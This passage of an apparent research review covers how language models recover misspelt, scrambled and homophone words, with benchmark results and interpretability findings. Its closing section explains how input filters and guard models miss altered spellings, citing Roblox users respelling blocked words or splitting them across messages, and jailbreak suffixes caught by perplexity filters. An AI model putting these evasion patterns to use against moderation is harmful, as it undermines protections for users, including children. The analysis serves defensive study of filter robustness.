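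Together with Kaplan and colleagues' test on capital cities, this is good evidence that models use the words they rebuild from fragments. It is less direct evidence about typos, because these questions were spelt correctly.

### Why more recovery does not mean more robustness

Yang and colleagues' results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, do not fit a pattern in which models that recover more words cope better with fragmented text. Such a pattern might be expected if models depend on recovered words.

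| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Change with single letters (points) | Highest recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |

Qwen has the lowest recovery score but loses the least accuracy. Llama recovers more words than Qwen and loses about fifteen times as much.

Timing may account for some of this. Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later, when they seem to help little in answering the question. Yang and colleagues found that, within a model family, models with stronger early recovery were more robust. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points. But the larger models may be more robust for other reasons too, and early recovery does not explain the differences between families.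 Mistral 7B had a broadly similar recovery pattern to Qwen2.5 7B but lost 58.4 points.

The scores may also depend as much on the method of reading hidden states as on the models. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on sentences that ended in a common misspelling. A method succeeded if the intended word was among the ten best matches for the hidden state at the last fragment. Comparing hidden states with the input vectors, as Kaplan and Yang had done in slightly different ways, gave an average success rate across layers of 89.2% for Olmo 3 7B and 0.1% for Gemma 3 12B.

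Gemma can recover some misspelt words. The researchers' own method, iLens, passes the hidden state through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other positions, and it found the intended word in Gemma 20.8% of the time. For Olmo, its rate was 34.9%, far below that of the simpler method. Even two models from the same series can differ greatly on the simpler method. Qwen3.5 scored 82.1% with 9 billion parameters and 43.7% with 27 billion.

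Qwen2.5's score of 53.8% could therefore be an underestimate. Much of the shortfall comes from longer tokens. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters, while Gemma 2 recovered over 80% of both. Either Qwen2.5 can answer questions without fully rebuilding the longer words, or it represents them in a form the method cannot detect. Recovery scores are more useful for comparing layers or interventions within one model than for ranking models from different families.

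### Typo neurons and typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues used real misspellings to test whether particular parts of the network respond to them. The task was to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they selected up to 5,000 definitions that it answered correctly. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most for the answer, as in "a youneg swan". One such typo reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.86 for Gemma 2 2B, but only to 0.95 for Gemma 2 27B.

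Simply looking for neurons that are more active after a typo would be misleading. Because "youneg" takes up two tokens, a neuron that helps to join fragments would respond to it even if it had nothing to do with spelling. The researchers therefore added a third version, in which they forced the correctly spelt "young" into two tokens, "y" and "oung". They gave each neuron n the score

Δₙ = sₙ(typo) − max(sₙ(clean), sₙ(split))

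where s is the neuron's average activation on each version of the definitions. A high score means that the neuron is more active for typos than for either intact or split words. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

All the models had many of these neurons in their middle layers. The Gemma models also had many in the early layers, while the Llama and Qwen models had more in the late ones. The researchers then set the typo neurons to zero and repeated the test. These are some of the accuracy results before and after.

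| Model | Definitions with a typo | Clean definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.92 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.96 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.93 |

The typo neurons clearly matter, but they aren't specific to typos. Switching them off in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy by 13 points on misspelt definitions and 16 on clean ones, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.87 with typos and 0.98 without. Accuracy also fell more on clean definitions in five of the other nine models. Three of the four Qwen models lost 4 or 5 points more on typos than on clean text, which may indicate some specialisation, but Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Overall, the results suggest that models handle typos with the same mechanisms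 they use for ordinary words rather than a separate spelling corrector.

The evidence for "typo heads", attention heads that respond to typos, is weaker. The researchers looked for heads whose attention became more concentrated or more spread out when a typo was present, and the strongest changes were towards more spread-out attention. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off these heads reduced accuracy on typos less than switching off random heads did (to 0.67, compared with 0.33). In Qwen2.5 3B the result was the reverse (0.41 for typo heads and 0.88 for random ones). The researchers switched off only 1.5% of the heads, which in the smallest Gemma model meant three, so a random selection could easily include an unusually important one.

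The method also can't distinguish a component that repairs a typo from one that a typo disrupts. Tsuji and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, where one of the supposed typo heads normally detects sentence boundaries and apparently malfunctions when a word is misspelt.

### Letters or context?

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that models use the wider context to help correct typos. They base this on the wider attention of the typo heads and on the many typo neurons in the middle layers, which earlier research links to processing context. They didn't test this conclusion by removing the context.

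Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Form Matters* that context made very little difference to how well the models recovered a scrambled word's meaning. They took passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and scrambled the inner letters of one word in each, so that "relationship", for example, became "relatinioshp". They varied how many of the inner letters they scrambled, from none to all, and how many of the surrounding words they kept, from all to none, replacing the others with underscores. They used five levels of each and tested all 25 combinations on Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

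To measure how well a model had recovered the word, they compared the hidden state at the last fragment of the scrambled word with that of the intact word. Their Semantic Reconstruction Score, or SemRecScore, at layer L is the cosine similarity of the two:

SemRecScore(L) = (xₒ · xₛ) / (‖xₒ‖ ‖xₛ‖)

Here xₒ is the hidden state of the original word and xₛ is that of the scrambled word's last fragment, both at layer L. Busigin and Pinter later used the same calculation for split words, but at a single late layer. Wang and colleagues checked that the score reflected the model's behaviour by comparing lightly and heavily scrambled versions of the same word. The version with the lower score nearly always led to next-token predictions further from those for the original word.

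When a quarter of a word's inner letters were scrambled, its hidden state started out unrelated to the original word but came very close to it by the last layer. When all of them were scrambled, the final similarity score was only about 0.5. Removing context hardly changed either result, though scores dropped slightly when none was left. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may treat such strings as unrelated words instead of matching them to the originals.

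They also found that, as they scrambled more letters, the last fragment attended more to the fragments of its own word, and that certain heads accounted for much of this. But they summed the attention over all the word's fragments, so if heavier scrambling splits a word into more fragments, the total could rise for that reason alone.

Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest the same. They normally gave the model the 100 tokens before a word, but retrieval rates were only slightly lower without those tokens.

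Context can still matter for correcting typos in general. All the target words in Wang and colleagues' experiment had at least ten letters. Sperduti and Moreo found that very few English words share all their letters as well as their first and last, so the letters of a long word nearly always identify it and context adds little. The experiment didn't include real-word errors such as "form" for "from", which only context can correct. It also tested only Llama models on English words with scrambled letters, so it doesn't cover phonetic misspellings or homophones.

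Measured recovery also depends on where researchers read the hidden state. In "I am originally form New York", the hidden state at "form" can't reflect "New York" because it comes later, but the states at later positions can draw on both. If a model works out the intended word only after reaching "New York", a measure that reads the hidden state at "form" will miss it. Most measures of recovery described here read a word only at its own last fragment, so they could underestimate the role of context. Yang and colleagues' main score searches the whole question, but their questions contained no misspellings.

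Both groups can therefore be partly right. The letters of a long non-word provide most of the clues to the intended word, and the network can often rebuild it within the misspelling's own fragments. When the letters give fewer clues, the model depends more on the rest of the text, and some of the correction may happen at later words.

### How far "units of meaning" is right

The idea that models work with units of meaning fits the middle and later layers fairly well. In these layers, the hidden state at a word's last fragment often resembles a representation of the whole word, and removing that representation or preventing it from forming makes answers worse. The typo neurons also fit this idea, because the network apparently processes a misspelt word as a harder case of an ordinary task.

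The second half of the claim, that models don't attend to characters, is much less accurate. Wang and colleagues found, by scrambling more letters, that recovery depends on how much of the original spelling survives. Information about letters is also available very early. *SubTokenTest* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B to predict how often different letters occurred in a word from the hidden state at the word's last token. The probes did badly on the input vectors, because the last token had not yet received any information about the others. Their performance rose sharply within the first two or three layers, about the depth at which Busigin and Pinter found fragments combining into words. This doesn't prove that the network uses the letter counts to recover the word, but it shows that they are available early enough for it to do so.

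The network also keeps access to the letters once it has a whole word. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked models to spell single tokens letter by letter, and Llama 3 8B got 94.4% of them completely right. A probe on the input vectors could predict the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of the four models, but it did progressively worse on later letters. When the researchers probed the hidden states as the model spelt out each token, accuracy in Llama 3 8B jumped just before the middle of the network and was almost perfect by the last layers. Spelling a word on request therefore relies on later layers than recognising it from its pieces does.

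Language models can be described as converting a word's spelling, which they receive as tokens, into a representation of the word, then using that representation for much of their later processing. The conversion is often incomplete. Kaplan and colleagues could match only about 40% of misspelt words to the original at the best layer, and Wang and colleagues found that the representations of fully scrambled words became only partly similar to those of the intact words. Two spellings of a word can therefore lead to the same answer but produce different hidden states, which matters for any safety filter that uses those states.

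## How reliable is the correction of typos and homophones?

A model can answer correctly even if its hidden states only partly match the intended word. To measure how often typos lead to wrong answers, researchers add typos to the questions in an existing test and compare the scores with those on the original questions. The results vary widely, largely because studies differ in which words they alter, how much they alter them, and how they measure the drop in scores.

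### Scrambled letters and unusual tokens

An early study, *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could undo almost any scrambling of letters within words. It used 418 sentences that the models were unlikely to have memorised, because they were about news from March to August 2023. The hardest version shuffled all the letters of every word, turning "won the 2023 Masters" into "wno het 2023 Meatsrs", and each model had to recover the original sentence.

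They measured success by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another:

Recovery rate = (Dₛ − Dᵣ) / Dₛ

Here Dₛ is the distance between the scrambled sentence and the original, and Dᵣ is the distance between the model's version and the original. A sentence that starts 100 edits away and ends up 5 away counts as 95% recovered. GPT-4 scored above 95% on fully scrambled text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and three other strong models of the time scored almost as high as GPT-4 when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much lower when those letters moved too.

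Cao and colleagues also asked the models questions about the scrambled sentences. To allow for lucky guesses, they measured each model's accuracy when random letters replaced the real ones, and counted only accuracy above that level. By this measure, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of its performance when the sentences were scrambled. On mathematical word problems with every word scrambled, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

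Scrambling is an unusual kind of damage, though, because it keeps every letter of the word, even when the result looks badly garbled. A real typo may delete a letter or replace it with a wrong one. The researchers also left the numerals unscrambled.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the spelling correct and changed only how words were split into tokens. They ran three models on 20 tests, either splitting words at random places or giving every letter its own token. The table shows the share of its normal performance that each model kept.

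| Model | Random splits (%) | Single letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Qwen's scores don't apply to language models in general, though they are sometimes quoted as if they did. OLMo, a model of the same size, lost more than a third of its performance when text was split into single letters. Unusual splits can also improve performance. They made Llama better at counting the letters in a word, and its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

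All three models had been trained to follow instructions. Models with only pre-training reacted very differently to single-letter tokens. When asked for a recipe, one replied "I aam glade tio hear", so it had apparently understood the request but took the odd tokens for bad spelling and imitated it. Zheng and colleagues varied the instruction training of a small model and found that separating the user's message and the reply into distinct turns was crucial. This fits the experiments with artificial grammars, where a faulty opening could push a model into a faulty mode.

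### Realistic typos

Models do worse on text that imitates real typing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that makes typos based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys, drops letters, and swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. It adds more typos to long words than to short ones. English readers judged 10 out of 15 resulting sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when the typos ignored the keyboard layout.

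One study tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. Scores fell in every family as the typos increased, but the size of the fall depended on the task. With typos in 10% of the words, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. Scores on mathematical word problems fell further, from around 40% to 27% with typos in 70% of the words. Scores on longer competition problems from 2025 and 2026 declined similarly.

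Typos mostly lowered scores less in English than in other languages. With typos in 10% of the words, the Gemma models scored slightly higher on English text than on the clean version, probably by chance, but lost 11.9% of their score in Russian. The Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Realistic typos also did less harm than arbitrary ones. With typos in 70% of the words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of the mathematical problems when the typos were keyboard slips, but only 12.0% when they were unrelated to the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training text contains many keyboard slips.

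They also found that instruction training raised scores on clean text without making models more resistant to typos. Zheng and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this only because the two studies measured different things. Instruction training stops a model from imitating bad spelling in its reply, but does not necessarily help it work out what a misspelt question means.

Three studies from 2026 tested commercial or more recent models. *At the Edge of Understanding* put typos into questions from a broad knowledge test. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*) changed one letter in 10% of the words in four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*) damaged the text much more heavily, giving each word in six multiple-choice tests a 50% chance of a typo.

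| Model | Study | Words with typos | Clean score (%) | Score with typos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | *At the Edge of Understanding* | 5% | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 87.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 86.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 90.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 90.5 | 75.8 |
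| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Romanou and colleagues | about 50% | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Romanou and colleagues | about 50% | 78.6 | 74.4 |

The scores from Zhu and colleagues are for neighbouring-key errors. None of these studies covers the newest models of late 2026, and scores are comparable only within a study. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4 points with about half the words damaged, while GPT-5.4 lost 9 with a tenth damaged, but the tests and the typos were different. GPT-4o mini's results are puzzling because typos in 5% of words lowered its score by 7 points, but raising the share to 75% lowered it by only 6 more.

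The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps. GPT-5.4's scores dropped more with reasoning switched on, though each of the four tests had only 100 questions. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average drop across typos, missing small words and extra spaces shrank slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

A model may also understand a misspelt word and still copy the error into its answer. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models sometimes wrote the broken words into their code, for example "numbe r" for "number". The logic was right, but the program couldn't run, whereas a reader would barely notice the same slip in ordinary prose.

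### When a typo removes the answer

Much of the loss in arithmetic comes from typos in numbers. Zhu and colleagues looked at 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean version of a problem and then received one with swapped characters. When a swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. If "15 apples" becomes "51 apples", the problem is still readable but has a different answer, so a person or model that solves it as typed would be marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues left digits and number words unchanged, so their results are a better guide to how well models cope with misspelt words.

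More generally, a typo does the most harm where nothing else in the text supplies the same information. In problems that contained irrelevant sentences, Zhu and colleagues damaged either the part needed for the solution, which lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, or an irrelevant passage of the same length, which lowered it by 2.5. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a small model that chooses between given answers. Typos in 20% of the characters changed 28% of its decisions on pairs of short, similarly worded sentences, but at most 3% on descriptions of patients, which usually mention several signs of the same condition.

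Zhu and colleagues' main explanation is different: typos break words into rare fragments, which they argue attract too much of the model's attention. They found that answers were more likely to become wrong when the text was more fragmented. But fragmentation alone can't explain losses of this size. When Zheng and colleagues split every word into single letters, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82% to 66%. When Zhu and colleagues swapped characters in only a tenth of the words, the same model's score on problems from that set fell from 70% to 42%. The two studies used different prompts, but the typos clearly did more damage with much less fragmentation, probably because they also altered numbers and letters. In another of Zhu's experiments, errors that imitated a scanner's misreadings produced more fragments than typos did but hardly affected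 accuracy, which the researchers suggest is because the model was more familiar with those fragments.

Having a model correct the text before it answers is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repair questions with neighbouring-key errors. The repairs recovered half of the lost accuracy in arithmetic but lowered the score on a reading test from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote passages it needed for the answer. A spell-checker helped with neighbouring-key errors but made results worse for swapped letters, sometimes changing the misspelt word to the wrong one. When the researchers restored the exact original tokens, performance returned to normal because the model then received the original question.

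### Do larger models cope better?

Zhao and colleagues state that model size does not guarantee robustness, whereas several other studies found that larger models handle typos better. Most of the disagreement disappears when the losses are expressed the same way. The next table shows how much the scores of the instruction-trained models in Zhao's study fell when 10% of the words had typos, averaged over tasks and languages. The losses in points are calculated from the published scores and percentages.

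| Family | Parameters | Loss in points | Loss as share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 1B | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 13B | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 4.0 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 2.9 | 5.7% |

The number of points a model loses to typos doesn't vary consistently with its size. As a share of the model's score on clean text, the loss shrinks steadily with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but shows no trend in Qwen. Comparing points makes a small model that is mostly guessing look too robust, because typos can't make its guesses much worse. Comparing shares only partly corrects for this, because the clean score includes lucky guesses.

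In Romanou and colleagues' tests, typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 34.2%, and the 70-billion-parameter version's from 64.7% to 57.6%. Most of the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The small model therefore lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the large one less than a fifth, although their losses in points were fairly close, at 9.3 and 7.1. Larger Qwen3 models also lost less, but the trend was weaker, with losses of 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

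Larger models also handled typos better in other tests. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, typos in 20% of the characters changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% for one with 9 billion, though these models differed in more than size. Tsuji and colleagues found that larger models in the Gemma 2 family coped better with a typo in a definition. Their task was simple and only one word had a typo, so a capable model could nearly always work out the intended word. Zhao's averages, by contrast, include translation, mathematics and languages the models know less well, where even the largest models tested had trouble with clean text.

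A model's training can matter more than its size. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, at 71.8%, but with typos it lost nearly nine times as many points as its successor of the same size, Qwen2.5 7B, which lost only 1.3. The test used a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result also weakens the suggestion by Zheng and colleagues, based on three models, that models with better scores on clean text are generally more robust.

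Within a model family, larger models usually lose a smaller share of their ability when the input has typos, but they still lose some. Size is a poor predictor of which of two models from different families will handle typos better.

### Homophones in ordinary questions

Homophone errors, such as "there" for "their", seem to do less harm than typos in ordinary questions, although they could be harder to handle because they produce no odd word fragments.

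Zhu and colleagues ran a small test in English, using errors that imitate the homophone mistakes of speech-recognition software. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on arithmetic problems with clean text, 93% with homophone errors at a rate of 10%, and 94% at 20%. Swapping characters at a rate of 10% lowered the score to 79%. On a reading test, none of these errors made a clear difference. With only 100 questions per test, differences of a few points mean little. Part of the drop in arithmetic probably comes from altered numbers, since swapping characters can turn 15 into 51.

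Japanese gives a similar result for a different reason. People usually type Japanese by its sound in Latin letters, and a program converts this into characters. Someone who types "sanka" may want "participation" (参加) and get "oxidation" (酸化), which sounds the same. If they type "sanak", the program converts the wrong sounds and may produce a meaningless string, so one typo can do more damage than in English.

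Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. Wrong and swapped keys consistently lowered accuracy, while homophones had a relatively limited effect. But their homophone test was mild. They replaced only words from a prepared list, and some pairs on it have similar meanings, such as 回答 and 解答, which can both mean "answer". They also left the answer options unchanged, so the models had clean text to compare with the question.

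Neither study shows that the models recovered the intended words, since the rest of the question may have been enough.

### Recovering the intended word

*Phun-Bench* tests recovery directly, in Chinese. One task replaces the characters in 1,098 well-known four-character idioms with others that have the same pronunciation. For example, 人杰地灵 (rén jié dì líng) becomes 仁截帝聆, which sounds identical but means nothing. The model must name the original idiom. The other task uses 1,684 sentences that each contain a pun, and the model must identify the altered word and give the word it stands for. Some results for models from 2024 and 2025 follow.

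| Model | Idiom recovered (%) | Pun word identified (%) | Intended word recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7 | 90.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 15.2 | 95.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.1 | 96.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 97.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4 | 98.0 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 97.7 | 99.0 | 81.3 |

All the models found at least 90% of the pun words, but none recovered more than about 81% of the intended words, and the smallest model recovered only 15%. Models may find accidental errors less often than puns, because the instructions told them that there was a pun. But a pun is meant to make some sense as written, so the intended word can be harder to recover than the word behind a simple mistake.

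The models made these mistakes even though they had learned how the characters are pronounced. GPT-4o could write 99.6% of the altered idioms in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, and name the right idiom from its pinyin 94.6% of the time. If errors in the two steps were independent, doing one after the other would succeed about 94% of the time, compared with 61.8% when the model went directly from the altered characters to the correct ones. For puns, the same calculation gives 82%, compared with 71.2% for the direct route.

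The researchers conclude that models connect homophones through pinyin, their written pronunciation, because a word appears next to its pinyin in training text far more often than next to a random string with the same sound. DeepSeek-R1's results support this, since it often wrote out the pinyin in its reasoning before answering and gained almost nothing on idioms from separating the steps. The calculation shows that using pinyin works, but not that models use it internally when they answer immediately. The finding also may not apply to English, where spelling already shows much of a word's sound.

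Larger Qwen3 models and models that reasoned before answering did better on these tasks. Reasoning therefore seems more clearly useful for homophones than for typos, perhaps because it lets the model write down the sound it needs.

### Repairing speech transcripts

Speech-recognition software makes homophone errors when it recognises the sounds correctly but writes a different word that sounds the same. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to correct such errors in about 126 hours of Mandarin recordings. When they only told a language model to watch for homophones, the error rate on those words rose slightly, from 3.60% to 3.70%.

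They then built a system that marks up to three suspicious places in a transcript. A language model, Qwen2.5 7B, proposes two alternatives. A version of BERT scores how natural each candidate sounds in context, and the system keeps the original unless an alternative is sufficiently better. The researchers tried it on transcripts from two speech recognisers, Whisper-v3 and the more accurate Qwen3-ASR.

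| Recogniser | Kind of word | Errors before repair (%) | Errors after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-v3 | Common | 6.43 | 5.07 |
| Whisper-v3 | Uncommon | 24.74 | 20.39 |
| Qwen3-ASR | Common | 2.19 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-ASR | Uncommon | 13.56 | 12.85 |

Repairing Whisper's transcripts reduced errors in both common and uncommon words. With Qwen3-ASR, repair fixed a few uncommon words but introduced errors in common ones that had been right. Since common words made up seven-eighths of the total, the overall error rate rose from 3.6% to about 4.6%. The more accurate the original transcript, the more likely a change is to be a mistake. Similarly, HubSpot's search corrector had to learn to leave most queries unchanged.

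Uncommon words remained much harder in every case. When the context strongly favours a common word, a model can choose it over the correct but rarer one, as the formula for interpreting typos predicts. Deliberate wordplay is an extreme case, because the speaker intends the less likely word. On 80 artificial recordings of humorous homophones, detailed instructions about such wordplay reduced Qwen3-ASR's error rate only from 15.2% to 13.9%.

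### Misspellings that keep the sound

Phonetic misspellings combine both problems, because they produce unusual fragments and their sound is a clue to the intended word. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) studied them in 12 Indian languages. It replaced letters with similar-sounding ones, such as a short vowel with a long one or one "s" sound with another, and compared the effect with that of substituting random letters.

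One study looked for the most harmful errors instead of typical ones. For each sentence, it identified the words that most affected the model's decision and tried misspelling them until the decision changed. When IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, judged whether reviews were positive or negative, these misspellings reduced its accuracy from 93.7% to 27.6%. Using random letters reduced it to 19.4%, and using letters that looked similar reduced it to 46.2%.

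Misspellings that kept the sound were a little less harmful than random ones, but this doesn't prove that the model used the sound. There are more random letters to choose from than similar-sounding ones, so the search has more chances to find a damaging error. Ghosh and colleagues use this argument to explain why similar sounds did more harm than similar shapes.

The four models tested had between 110 and 278 million parameters and only sorted text into categories. So the results are a poor guide to how a modern chat assistant would handle the same misspellings, but they may be more relevant to input filters, some of which are also small classifiers.

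## Why can an input filter miss what the model understands?

An input filter and the model behind it receive the same message but process it separately. The model can often give a good answer even if it only partly recovers a misspelt word. The filter has to make a yes-or-no decision, and a misspelling may change the evidence it uses to decide.

Suppose the operator of a cookery assistant has banned the subject of pineapple, and a user accidentally leaves out a "p" and types "Does pineaple go on pizza?" The model would almost certainly understand the question, but whether the message reaches the model depends on the kind of filter in front of it.

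### Word lists

A word-list filter searches the message for exact strings of letters. "Pineaple" isn't on the list, so the message passes. The filter still blocks every message with the standard spelling, including most messages about pineapple from users who don't know about the ban, and it takes almost no compute.

A looser version blocks any word within one or two letter edits of a banned one. This works well for "pineapple", because "pineaple" is one edit away and few English words resemble it. It works less well for short words. If the operator bans "pear" and sets the limit at one edit, the filter also blocks "bear", "year", "peer" and "pea", but misses the homophone "pair", which is two edits away. Adding "pair" to the list would block every mention of a pair of scissors, because a word list ignores context.

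### Classifiers trained on examples

Many filters are classifiers, which developers train on examples of acceptable and forbidden messages. Some older ones counted words. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, tested a spam filter of this type on misspelt emails. It had learned from 700 emails which of 2,500 common words pointed to spam. The researchers misspelt the most telling words in the test emails, with at most two edits per word. Accuracy fell from 98% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. A misspelt word was no longer one of the 2,500, so the filter treated it as absent. The filter still counted the other words, which is presumably why it did better than guessing.

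They also tested Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a comment is. They took 2,380 comments that Perspective had rated as more toxic than not, and in each one they misspelt only the word whose removal lowered the score most. The predicted toxicity fell by 32%. In one example, replacing a letter of "stupid" with an asterisk reduced a comment's score from 86% to 8%. Ordinary typos would lower scores less on average, because most would fall on words that matter less to the score. Gong and colleagues proposed correcting the spelling before filtering, but that can introduce new errors.

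Newer classifiers, often called guard models, are themselves language models. They can rebuild a word from its fragments to some extent, so they may still treat "pineaple" as "pineapple". But many are much smaller than the model they protect, which usually makes them worse at handling typos.

Training on altered text doesn't fully solve the problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small guard model trained partly on thousands of deliberately altered messages. These are some of its results on Russian requests.

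| Text | Harmful requests missed (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Random symbols inserted | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Random symbols substituted | 12.2 | 12.7 |

The model still caught about nine in ten of the altered harmful requests. With odd spelling, its false alarms increased even more than its misses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the clean and altered sets differed in more than spelling. The published error rates and overall scores imply that about 7% of the clean requests were harmful, compared with about 43% of the altered ones.

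Guard models may make such errors partly because they rely too much on individual words. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found that the model had flagged harmless messages because of words such as "charge" and "punish". Misspelling such a word could plausibly keep a guard model from flagging a harmful message, though the analysis did not test misspellings.

A message can also differ from a classifier's training examples in many ways other than spelling. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten guard models, reports a gap of 57.2 percentage points between accuracy on public test prompts and on new ones. A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a guard model will recognise a request in an unfamiliar form.

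### Altered spellings on Roblox

In most experiments, a program alters the words by fixed rules, but people who want to get past a filter can watch how it reacts and try again. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million chat messages from public servers of four games on Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage users. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash marks, so users can see at once what the filter caught.

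The researchers selected 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked and analysed 12,612 messages to see how these users responded. Some sent a blocked word again but spelt it as it sounds, added or removed letters, or replaced letters with digits and symbols. Others used code words or tried one variant after another. The most common technique in the sample was to split a word or sentence across several messages, which requires no misspelling and is likely to get past a filter that judges each message separately.

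Altered spellings can therefore get past the filter of a very large platform, even though Roblox says its filter uses AI to consider context. We can't tell from the recordings how often this happens, because a misspelling that the filter caught appears only as a row of hash marks. Some of the odd spellings may also have been accidental, since many of the players were children and the researchers extracted the text from video with software that makes some errors. The messages were meant for other players, and a language model might not have understood every spelling that those players did.

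Kaushik and colleagues recommend catching altered spellings by approximate matching, with regularly updated lists of slang. Language models would then handle harms that become clear only over a whole conversation, such as an adult gaining a child's trust to exploit them.

### Filters for improbable text

Some filters ignore the subject of a message and check only how unusual its text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which a language model calculates from the probability it gives each token in the message:

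perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), summed over the n tokens

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this filter against jailbreaks in which a program searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. These strings are mostly gibberish, and the filter caught practically all of them, whether it scored whole messages or windows of ten tokens.

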